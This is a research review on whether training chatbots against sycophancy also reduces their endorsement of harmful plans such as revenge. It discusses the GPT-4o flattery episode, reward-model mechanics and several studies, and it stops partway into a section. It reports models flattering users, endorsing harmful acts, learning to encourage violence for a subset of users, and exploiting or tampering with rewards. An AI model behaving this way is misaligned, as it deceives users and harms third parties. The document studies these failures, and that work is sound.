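# Whether anti-sycophancy training reduces validation of harmful plans

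## What anti-sycophancy training changes and what counts as validating a harmful plan

In research on AI chatbots, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests. Factual sycophancy means agreeing with a false claim, or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Social sycophancy means affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image more than is warranted. Researchers had described the behavior for several years before April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT. Since then, AI developers have trained their chatbots to agree and flatter less.

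Sycophancy is familiar as empty praise, but it is more serious when an angry user with a plan to harm someone wants to hear that the plan is justified, and the model agrees. Training against flattery may not make a model less willing to give that approval. Whether it does depends partly on what the training changes and partly on what counts as approval.

### How training on preferences produces an agreeable model

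A chatbot begins as a language model trained to predict text. The developer fine-tunes it on examples of good replies, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The trained model's behavior depends heavily on where this score, called the reward signal, comes from.

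In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called the preference model or reward model, to give every reply a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so equal scores mean an even chance. The developer uses these scores to train the chatbot, and nothing in the procedure separates a reply that raters liked because it was right from one they liked because it took their side.

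Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied what raters preferred in 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. They had a language model label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

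Newer evidence gives even less reason to blame raters for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three preference datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a site where members of the public vote between two models' replies), and 1.5 in Community Alignment (a dataset with annotators from five countries). Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, for instance when the user was right.

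One of their finer breakdowns covers moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. For these claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This result bears directly on harmful plans, because a user who insists that a colleague deserves to suffer is making a similar claim. Of the raters, the Arena voters also most resemble ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button, since they vote as users of an open site and not as paid annotators.

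Even a slight bias among raters toward agreement can matter, because training amplifies it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) model idealized training as multiplying the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescaling, where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favors high scores. Agreement with users' false beliefs then rises exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When β is small, this means that agreeing replies have a higher average score. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.3 more than every correcting one. Agreement rises to about 25 percent at β = 1 and about 53 percent at β = 5, with no change in the raters' bias. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief before training, there is little to amplify.

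Pressure to agree can come from raters, but also from the written criteria that developers give to language models used as graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that criteria for admirable values can reward agreement. They asked a model to write a grading rubric for supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and the rubric penalized replies that "challenge the user's position." Training a small Llama model against 20 rubrics of this kind produced inappropriate agreement on 39.9 percent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 percent for rubrics that stressed the opposite values. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had picked the values most likely to show it. They found a larger effect after training, when placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models. A developer could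 therefore correct its preference data and still release a chatbot that agrees when it shouldn't.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later described it from inside the company in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

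GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. For the spring update, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then gave each of these to some users and compared the results in an A/B test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version known internally as HH won because users preferred its replies and came back to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH by hand and reported that it felt off. It was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated the user in over-the-top language. Staff opened a channel to discuss the problem, but the company went ahead with the rollout, which began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day.

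Users complained at once. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded on Sunday that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying." That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The programmer Willison (2025) compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's vibe with one to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. Willison first thought the old wording was the cause, but later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that it was not and that the edit was a stopgap. The full rollback started on Monday and took around 24 hours. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users already had the earlier version back and that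 paying users would follow, Fortune reported.

OpenAI first said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which left the model "overly supportive but disingenuous." In its second explanation, it said that the update had combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

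OpenAI also explained why it had not stopped the release. Its launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although sycophancy went against its published guidelines for model behavior. The automated tests and A/B results looked good. OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for sycophancy, but some of them still said the model's behavior seemed slightly wrong. Managers weighed those doubts against the favorable results and launched, which OpenAI described as "the wrong call." Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

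A small example shows how the added reward could tip the balance. The numbers are invented. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is the primary score plus w times the feedback score, where w is the weight that the developer gives to feedback:

- candid reply: 0.8 + 0.3w
- flattering reply: 0.5 + 0.9w

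The totals are equal at w = 0.5, and the flattering reply scores higher above that weight. The candid reply scores 0.86 to the flattering reply's 0.68 at w = 0.2, but 1.10 to 1.40 at w = 1. In the earlier example, the same gap of 0.3 raised agreement from 20 to 53 percent under strong training.

Weakening the primary reward has the same effect as raising w, the weight on feedback. When w is 0.3, the candid reply leads the flattering one by 0.89 to 0.77. If other changes to the training halve the influence of the primary score and w stays the same, the flattering reply leads by 0.52 to 0.49. OpenAI's second explanation involves both a weaker primary reward and more weight on feedback, which may be why changes that passed inspection individually failed together.

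OpenAI described the resulting behavior as going beyond flattery to validating doubts, "fueling anger," "urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. The company treated praise for poor ideas and encouragement of angry users as one problem with one cause. If that is right, one change might fix both. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it did not compare versions trained with and without the thumbs signal in either explanation, or count how often the model had encouraged anyone to act.

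The version restored in the rollback also had the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, and Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates applied to GG too. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

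### What developers can change

OpenAI promised to steer its core training away from sycophancy, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and let behavioral problems block a release. In the reward example, a developer can lower w, strengthen the primary reward, or subtract a penalty from the reward for replies that agree too much. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before the training. At w = 1, any penalty above 0.3 on the flattering reply gives the candid reply the higher reward again.

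Other researchers have worked on the scoring system. Sharma and colleagues began the input to Anthropic's preference model with a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Picking replies by the resulting scores gave more truthful answers than picking them by the ordinary scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing preference data so that it does not reward agreement with claims that need correcting.

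The methods called "anti-sycophancy training" might have quite different effects on the validation of harmful plans. Lowering w removes some of the reward for pleasing the user wherever that reward occurs, including in conversations about revenge. A penalty affects only replies that meet its definition of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's message implies a false belief. A penalty built on that definition might not change the score of a reply that tells an angry user revenge is deserved, because the reply may contain no false statement about the world.

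### Five things a reply can do

Suppose a user writes: "A colleague took credit for my project and got the promotion I was due. I'm furious. I'm going to make him suffer for it. He deserves it. Help me plan it." A reply could do any of the following.

| What the reply does | Invented illustration |
|---|---|
| Accepts the factual claim | "He took credit for work that was yours." |
| Validates the feeling | "It makes sense that you are furious." |
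| Endorses the action morally | "He has this coming, and you would be right to do it." |
| Assists the action | The reply supplies a plan, or information that would help carry one out. |
| Challenges the user | "Making him suffer would be wrong, and I think you would regret it." |

The colleague may well have taken the credit, but hurting him in revenge would still be wrong. The model has only the user's side of the story, so it should treat the story as a claim, not an established fact. If the story is false and the model had reason to doubt it, accepting it is factual sycophancy, even if the reply condemns the plan.

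Validating the feeling is a separate matter, because the anger is real whether or not the story is accurate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a reply sycophantic only if the user has signaled a belief, preference or self-image, the model has shifted toward it, and the shift has damaged the reply's honesty or judgment, for example by leaving out a correction the user needed. Warmth alone does not meet the last condition, so validating a feeling is not sycophantic by itself. The paper also distinguishes three kinds of alignment, with a user's facts, judgments and emotions, which correspond closely to the first three rows of the table.

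Emotional validation can still become moral endorsement. "It makes sense that you are furious" is about a feeling, but "It makes sense that you want to make him suffer" is ambiguous, and a user looking for permission may hear it as approval. Leaving out an objection can have a similar effect. On the scale that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use, a reply that omits a relevant objection counts as closer to validation than a neutral reply does. Someone who asks only for comfort may not need a lecture, but when someone has just announced a plan to hurt a colleague, a sympathetic reply that ignores the plan does nothing to challenge it.

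A model can morally endorse a harmful plan without helping to carry it out. For example, it might decline to help but add that the colleague deserves whatever happens. It can also give practical help in a neutral tone without expressing an opinion. Safety testing has traditionally concentrated on practical help. OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a launch in 2025 focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A model could do well on the tests for malicious use and still encourage a person with a grudge. Safe completions, which are replies trained to be as helpful as safety limits allow, also mainly concern the help a model gives.

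Finally, a challenge can accompany almost any of the other kinds of response. The best reply to the invented message probably acknowledges the anger, treats the theft of credit as plausible and plainly opposes the revenge. A worse reply objects to the revenge but then provides the plan anyway. A single agreeableness score would describe both replies poorly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore grade the response to each claim separately and label the whole reply by its most serious failure.

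### The question and the views on it

The question is whether a model trained to flatter and agree less, with data and graders that do not target harmful plans, also tells fewer users than before that a harmful plan is right, justified or deserved. If it does, the training has carried over to a behavior it did not directly address. A fair test has to measure moral endorsement separately from practical assistance, which other safety training may have reduced in the meantime. It also has to separate endorsement from emotional validation, or a model that has only become colder will look safer. Comparing one commercial release with the next is weak evidence because other things change between releases. GPT-5, for example, differed from GPT-4o in much more than its agreeableness.

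Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did the reverse of anti-sycophancy training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Llama model with ordinary safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some users expressed a strong wish to do something harmful and rewarded the model for supporting them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug abuse, and it sometimes offered advice on carrying them out. When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded such replies, the model still learned to give them to those users, whom it recognized from cues about their character, while behaving properly with the rest.

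Rewarding a model for pleasing people was enough to produce both moral endorsement and practical assistance, and the harmful habits spread to scenarios outside the training, so a common cause seems likely. Yet scores on two of the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues often barely changed, and in the 2 percent condition they did not change at all. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. The users were simulated and the model was small, so the rates may not transfer to current systems, but the warning about measurement should. A good score on a standard sycophancy test is poor evidence that a model will not endorse a harmful plan.

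Three views on the question have some support. The first is that agreeing too readily is a single habit, so a model trained to push back, hold its position and speak frankly will also approve of revenge less often. Those three behaviors are among the signs that Anthropic's sycophancy classifier checks for, according to a passage quoted by Willison. The second view is that moral endorsement is a separate behavior that will persist until developers train against it directly. The third and most pessimistic is that models will return to approving too readily whatever developers do in training, because users like warmth and companies need to keep those users.

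## The view that less agreeable models also endorse fewer harmful plans

On this view, rewarding a model for pleasing people teaches it to drop correct answers under pressure, overpraise weak work and take the user's side in quarrels. Training that works against this shared cause should therefore weaken all of these habits. Telling an aggrieved user that revenge is justified is another way of pleasing them, so it should also become rarer, even if the training never covers revenge.

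The best-supported part of this argument is that rewarding a model for gaining approval can make it sycophantic. Whether such rewards are the main cause of sycophancy is now disputed, and training against one kind of sycophancy has had mixed effects on others. The claim that endorsement of harmful plans would decline along with other kinds of sycophancy is mostly an assumption.

### Reward for approval as a common cause

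OpenAI partly blamed the GPT-4o episode on a reward signal based on users' ratings. Shapira and colleagues modeled how training amplifies a reward for agreement, and also measured how often real reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they collected 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

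They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more sycophantic answers where the scores favored agreement and fewer where they favored correction. The reward therefore predicts which way the behavior shifts, as the argument requires. But the reward models favored correction on most prompts, and every question had a factual answer.

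*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much sycophancy is present before preference training. The study tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On tests of factual, opinion and social sycophancy, models trained on example replies already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy scores they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the social test, the largest increase generally came with the training on example replies. A defender of the shared-cause argument can answer that the reward for approval still influenced the models indirectly, because frontier models that had gone through preference training wrote many of those examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this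 out.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did find that preference training had a large effect on one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. The rate at which it abandoned correct answers under pressure rose from 12 to 32 percent. Yet the preferred replies in the training data were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. In the part of the data that caused most of the increase, a large model that often gives way to users had written the preferred replies, and a small model that rarely does so had written the rejected ones. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the trained model's rate fell to 0.6 percent. Sycophancy can apparently pass from one model to another through innocuous text, even when no rater favors agreement, so removing users' ratings from the reward would not prevent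 this kind of transfer.

The two teams' results for OLMo differ partly because they used different tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such conflicting findings are partly an artifact. How often a model changes its answer depends on both how far the user's claim moves it and how firmly it held the answer initially, and later training mostly affects the firmness.

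A more basic objection is that factual sycophancy may have little to do with seeking the user's approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told four frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim swayed the models by a similar amount in both cases. The models also followed false claims more often when the prompt attributed them to a credible outside source, such as an expert, than when it attributed them to the user. On this account, the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt asserts. Training it to weigh evidence better might do nothing to reduce its endorsement of revenge plans, because a user who says that a colleague deserves to suffer is asking for a moral judgment.

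### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which began with a random sample of 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, or 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27 percent of these guidance conversations, careers 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent.

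Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks for frankness, firmness and proportionate praise, found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. By these figures, about a third of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that subject had the most sycophantic conversations.

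Users also argued with Claude more often about relationships, in 21 percent of conversations versus an average of 15 percent on other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral when a user objects and it has heard only one side.

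To change this, Anthropic identified how users had pressured Claude into agreeing with them, such as by criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It built synthetic relationship scenarios around these patterns. In training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

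Anthropic tested the new models on conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave a new model part of a conversation as if it were the model's own, then graded its next reply. The test is deliberately hard because Claude tries to stay consistent with what it has already said. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, which was also trained with the new data, both improved across guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user wanted praise for a piece of writing and then an estimate of their intelligence based on it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview declined to estimate their intelligence from so little information.

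Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new data contributed without a counterfactual, such as a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship scenarios. The grader was also a Claude model, though staff checked a small subset of its decisions by hand.

Even if the scenarios caused the whole improvement, they would mainly show that a skill learned in one subject carries over to another. Users insist and give one-sided accounts in conversations about money as well as love, so a model that learned to withstand this in one could do the same in the other. The test did not measure approval of harm, which is a different behavior. The constitution used for grading also covers much more than sycophancy, so if Opus 4.7 did approve of revenge less often, that might be because the grader penalized bad ethics directly.

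Still, some of these conversations involve something close to a grievance. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude agrees that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user, based only on the user's account. Someone planning revenge similarly describes being hurt by a person who isn't there to respond. A model that doesn't endorse the accusation based on one side's account at least gives the user less justification for retaliating. But Anthropic did not measure violence or plans for it, and a model also has to oppose revenge when the complaint is true.

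### Training on one kind of sycophancy and testing another

Controlled experiments can supply the comparison that Anthropic lacked, though mostly on smaller models and narrower behaviors. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is the early template for this work. Wei and colleagues added user opinions to public language tasks with known answers, to teach the model that a claim's truth does not depend on the user's opinion.

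In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to be less sycophantic without a fixed set of correct answers. They recorded how a model responded to a plain question, then trained it to respond the same way when the user added a preference for a wrong answer. One version of the method matches the model's words and another matches its internal activations. Training on three sets of questions reduced sycophancy on a fourth. For example, matching activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small model, raised the rate of resisting the user's suggestion from 49 to 64 percent. The team separately trained models to resist harmful requests, so its results do not show whether one kind of training helps with the other.

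This method also seems hard to apply to revenge. For a factual question, the model's answer without the user's opinion in the prompt can serve as the standard, but removing the opinion from "he deserves it, help me make him suffer" leaves hardly any question to answer. Irpan and colleagues note that their method assumes the model behaves well on the plain prompt, and could otherwise make it consistently unsafe.

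O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) test carry-over more directly in *A Few Bad Neurons*. As a baseline for their own method, they trained Gemma-2-2B on data like Wei and colleagues' and gave it several sycophancy tests. In each row below, a higher number means more sycophancy.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Siding with the user over a friend | −0.28 | −1.82 |
| Shifting position to match the user's | 4.39 | −0.36 |
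| Favoring an idea because it is the user's | 0.53 | −0.74 |
| Accepting delusional statements | 2.90 | 3.52 |
| Choosing the sycophantic answer on philosophy | 90% | 80% |

The first row supports the optimistic view. The training used language tasks with randomized opinions and nothing about quarrels between friends, yet it made the model less likely to take the user's side in one. However, a negative score means that the model favors the friend, and after training it was also biased against ideas because they were the user's. It may have learned to oppose users rather than to judge what they say. It also became more accepting of delusional statements, which could be dangerous when a user's grievance is itself delusional. These results come from one small, fairly old model, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also found that a chatbot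 persona's tendency to change factual answers under pressure does not necessarily predict how kindly it will judge a user's work.

### Directions inside the model

If several kinds of sycophancy share a cause, they might also share some internal mechanisms. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Researchers can steer a model by adding such a vector to its activations, or subtracting it from them, as the model writes.

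Yang and colleagues built a sycophancy vector from 450 questions on politics, philosophy and language research. For each question, they recorded the activations a when the model gives the answer that the user favors and when it gives the other answer. The vector v is the average difference:

v = average of [a(agreeing answer) − a(other answer)]

They then steered the models on 20 open-ended prompts involving plausible but misguided beliefs, and had another model rate the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the vector raised the rating from 23 to about 50 in one model and from about 22 to 42 in another, but barely changed it in the third. So a vector derived from multiple-choice opinions can also affect free-form advice. Subtracting it, as a developer would want to do, lowered the ratings by only 5 to 11 points, and in two of the three models the drop was no larger than the noise.

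A general disposition to be critical may matter as much as anything specific to sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made vectors that capture the difference between a model playing a role and the same model acting as its default assistant, and these rivaled a vector built specifically to control sycophancy. The result fits the optimistic view, since a skeptical character should also be skeptical of harmful plans such as revenge.

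In each of two small open models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported factual sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, including on new questions and under new forms of pressure. A less hopeful result was that the researchers found no consistent evidence that overpraising a user's work or validating a user's moral views relied on the same mechanism. They conclude that sycophancy may not be a single failure, and leave open whether one intervention could fix all of it.

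The smaller weight set also made the models worse at accepting good corrections from credible sources, and complete frontier models show a similar trade-off. Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggested answer 21 percent of the time when it came from the user and 27 percent when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 percent. Resistance to changing answers might help when a user keeps arguing for revenge, provided that the model's first answer opposed it.

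### From taking the user's side to endorsing harm

Researchers have long suspected that sycophancy leads to worse behavior. In 2024, Denison and colleagues treated it as the mild end of a range of behaviors in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. At the other end, the model tampers with the reward itself. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) adapted their tasks, starting with agreement on philosophical questions and moving on to flattery about a poem the user wrote for a graduate school application.

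*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on sycophantic answers raised measures of misalignment, including tests of deception and open-ended questions about values, by less than five percentage points. A larger rise would be expected if mild sycophancy readily grew into general misconduct. The measures may have missed a link between sycophancy and revenge, but the small rise is evidence against a strong link with misconduct in general.

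In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, some simulated users rewarded support for harmful acts, and models trained on that feedback came to morally endorse harm. It does not follow that training a model to stop agreeing with users about philosophy or relationships would remove that endorsement.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether anti-sycophancy training reduces endorsement of harmful plans. In its method, a model lists the other people affected by a user's conduct, writes several replies, and judges which replies the user and each of those people could accept. Training then favors replies that everyone accepts over replies that someone would veto. The average rate at which four models endorsed statements of intent to cause harm fell from 34.4 to 3.4 percent.

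That rate counts only replies that take an explicit stand. Before training, one model, Qwen3-8B, took a stand on 16 percent of the harmful statements and endorsed about half of those. Afterward, it took a stand on 86 percent and endorsed 3 percent of those. As a share of all replies, explicit endorsement fell from about 8 percent to 2 percent, while explicit criticism rose from about 7 percent to 83 percent. The main change was that the model took a stand far more often. The statements also cover ordinary wrongdoing, such as a user admitting to cheating on a girlfriend.

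This is strong evidence that developers can train a model to stop endorsing harm, but not that training on other topics has the same effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their four datasets, so the model that stopped endorsing harmful statements had been trained on harmful statements. They tuned the method on general advice questions and reused the settings unchanged, which shows only that the same method works on both kinds of data. They did not train a model on the advice questions alone and then test it on the harmful statements. That experiment would not be hard to run, since the team has released its code and preference data.

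## The view that moral endorsement has to be trained away separately

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stopped models from endorsing harmful statements by training them on such statements. On the second view, less direct training is unlikely to work, because correcting a user's mistakes, withholding empty praise and judging whether an action is right are different skills. A model can learn the first two without improving at the third. A developer who wants a chatbot to oppose revenge would have to train it on revenge, or at least on moral judgment. OpenAI's training on conversations about harming others is already separate from its work on sycophancy.

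### A true grievance leaves nothing to correct

Factual questions have right answers, so developers can train a model to give them. When a user insists that Nice is the capital of France, a developer can write the correct reply, score other replies against it, and repeat this for thousands of questions. Much of the research is about errors of this kind. Of the 70 papers reviewed in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors, 30 covered agreement with opinions, values or moral stances, 12 covered praise, and 11 covered the validation of emotions.

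A revenge plan may contain no factual error for the model to correct. If the colleague in the earlier example really did take the credit, the model can describe the wrong accurately and still conclude that the colleague deserves to suffer. Getting the facts right may even make the approval more convincing.

A model can also endorse an action while contradicting the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them. This reply disagrees with the user's statement but tells them what they probably hoped to hear. Their 2025 preprint of the same title notes that social sycophancy "can even conflict with previously studied notions of sycophancy." Training that simply rewarded disagreement could therefore do harm,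 because a model should agree with a user who has doubts about a plan for revenge.

Ye and colleagues expect that a model trained to resist factual pushback may remain very sycophantic in social and emotional conversations. They infer this from conflicting test results and did not run a training experiment. Their survey of 106 experts gives some support to the opposing view. Nearly nine in ten agreed that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy, and the experts rated giving way on facts and giving way on opinions as about equally sycophantic. However, two kinds of sycophancy can have the same cause and still need different remedies.

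### How often models endorse what users do

Cheng and colleagues published the largest measurement of moral endorsement in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had found the writer at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

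The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. According to Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the figure covers these two sets. It makes sense only as a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The third set, called Problematic Action Statements, is the most relevant to harmful plans. It contains 6,560 sentences from another Reddit advice forum in which people describe something they have done or might do. One writer considers lying about having mailed documents, and another considers copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work. The researchers used GPT-4o to select the sentences and sort them into 20 categories of potential harm, the largest being harm to relationships, irresponsible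 behavior and self-harm. Two assistants checked a sample of 388 sentences. One judged 85 percent of them harmful to affirm, and the other 97 percent. On average, the models endorsed 47 percent of the actions.

That rate depends on how the team coded endorsement. A GPT-4o grader gave each reply one of four labels: explicit rejection of the action, explicit endorsement, implicit endorsement (such as answering the question without comment on the action), or neutral. Human checkers could reliably confirm the difference between the first two labels but not between the last two. The main results therefore use only explicit replies:

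endorsement rate = explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit rejections)

The median model replied explicitly to only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, or about 22 percent. If it endorsed 47 percent of those, it openly approved of roughly one statement in ten. That is still a lot of approval for lying and forgery, but far less than half of all replies. The preprint reports that, under other ways of counting, models still endorse actions much more than humans do.

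The published figures otherwise differ little from the preprint's. The preprint has 50 percent where the *Science* paper has 49, and for advice requests it has 47 points where the *Science* paper has 48. The preprint gives the number of problematic statements as 6,560 in the main text and 6,344 in the methods, and the *Science* paper uses 6,560. Both versions report rates of 51 percent for the Reddit posts and 47 percent for the problematic statements.

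None of the three sets isolates revenge. The closest example is a user who makes someone wait out of spite. Cheng and colleagues explain that a sycophantic reply might encourage the user or help them follow through, so their measure can combine moral endorsement with practical assistance. Most of the statements are also single sentences about everyday misconduct, without the long account of being wronged that usually comes with a plan for revenge.

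### What endorsement does to the person who receives it

The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
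|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral style of reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repair meant apologizing, doing something to improve the situation, or changing one's behavior. The percentages compare people who got the sycophantic reply with people who got the other reply. On the seven-point scales, the live chat changed belief in being right by about one point and willingness to repair by about half a point.

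Participants also preferred the model that took their side. The preprint, which covers the first and third experiments, reports that they rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality in both and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. They trusted its competence 6 percent more in the first experiment and 8 percent more in the third, and its morals 6 and 9 percent more. According to Stanford Report, they rated both kinds of AI equally objective, so they did not seem to notice the bias. The models seldom wrote outright that the user was right and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language.

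These effects are probably larger than the effect of approval alone, because the live chat experiment compared approval with condemnation and had no group that talked to a neutral model. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The experiment also measured willingness to apologize, not willingness to retaliate.

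One result especially supports the second view. Whether a reply endorsed people's conduct affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. Whether the reply was warm or machine-like made no significant difference. A developer could therefore remove a chatbot's gushing tone and leave the effect of endorsement in place.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbot replies, found that excitement, one form of sycophancy, was associated with positive perceptions of the AI, but obsequiousness was not. If developers respond mainly to users' complaints, they will work on groveling before they work on calm, well-phrased approval of bad conduct.

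### Siding with both parties to a quarrel

When a model approves of something that Reddit users condemn, it may have different moral standards. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed a test that distinguishes different standards from sycophancy. They took 1,591 posts in which the forum had sided with the writer, then used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other party's point of view. A model with consistent standards should blame only one of the two narrators. The moral sycophancy score is the share of pairs in which the model tells both that they are not at fault.

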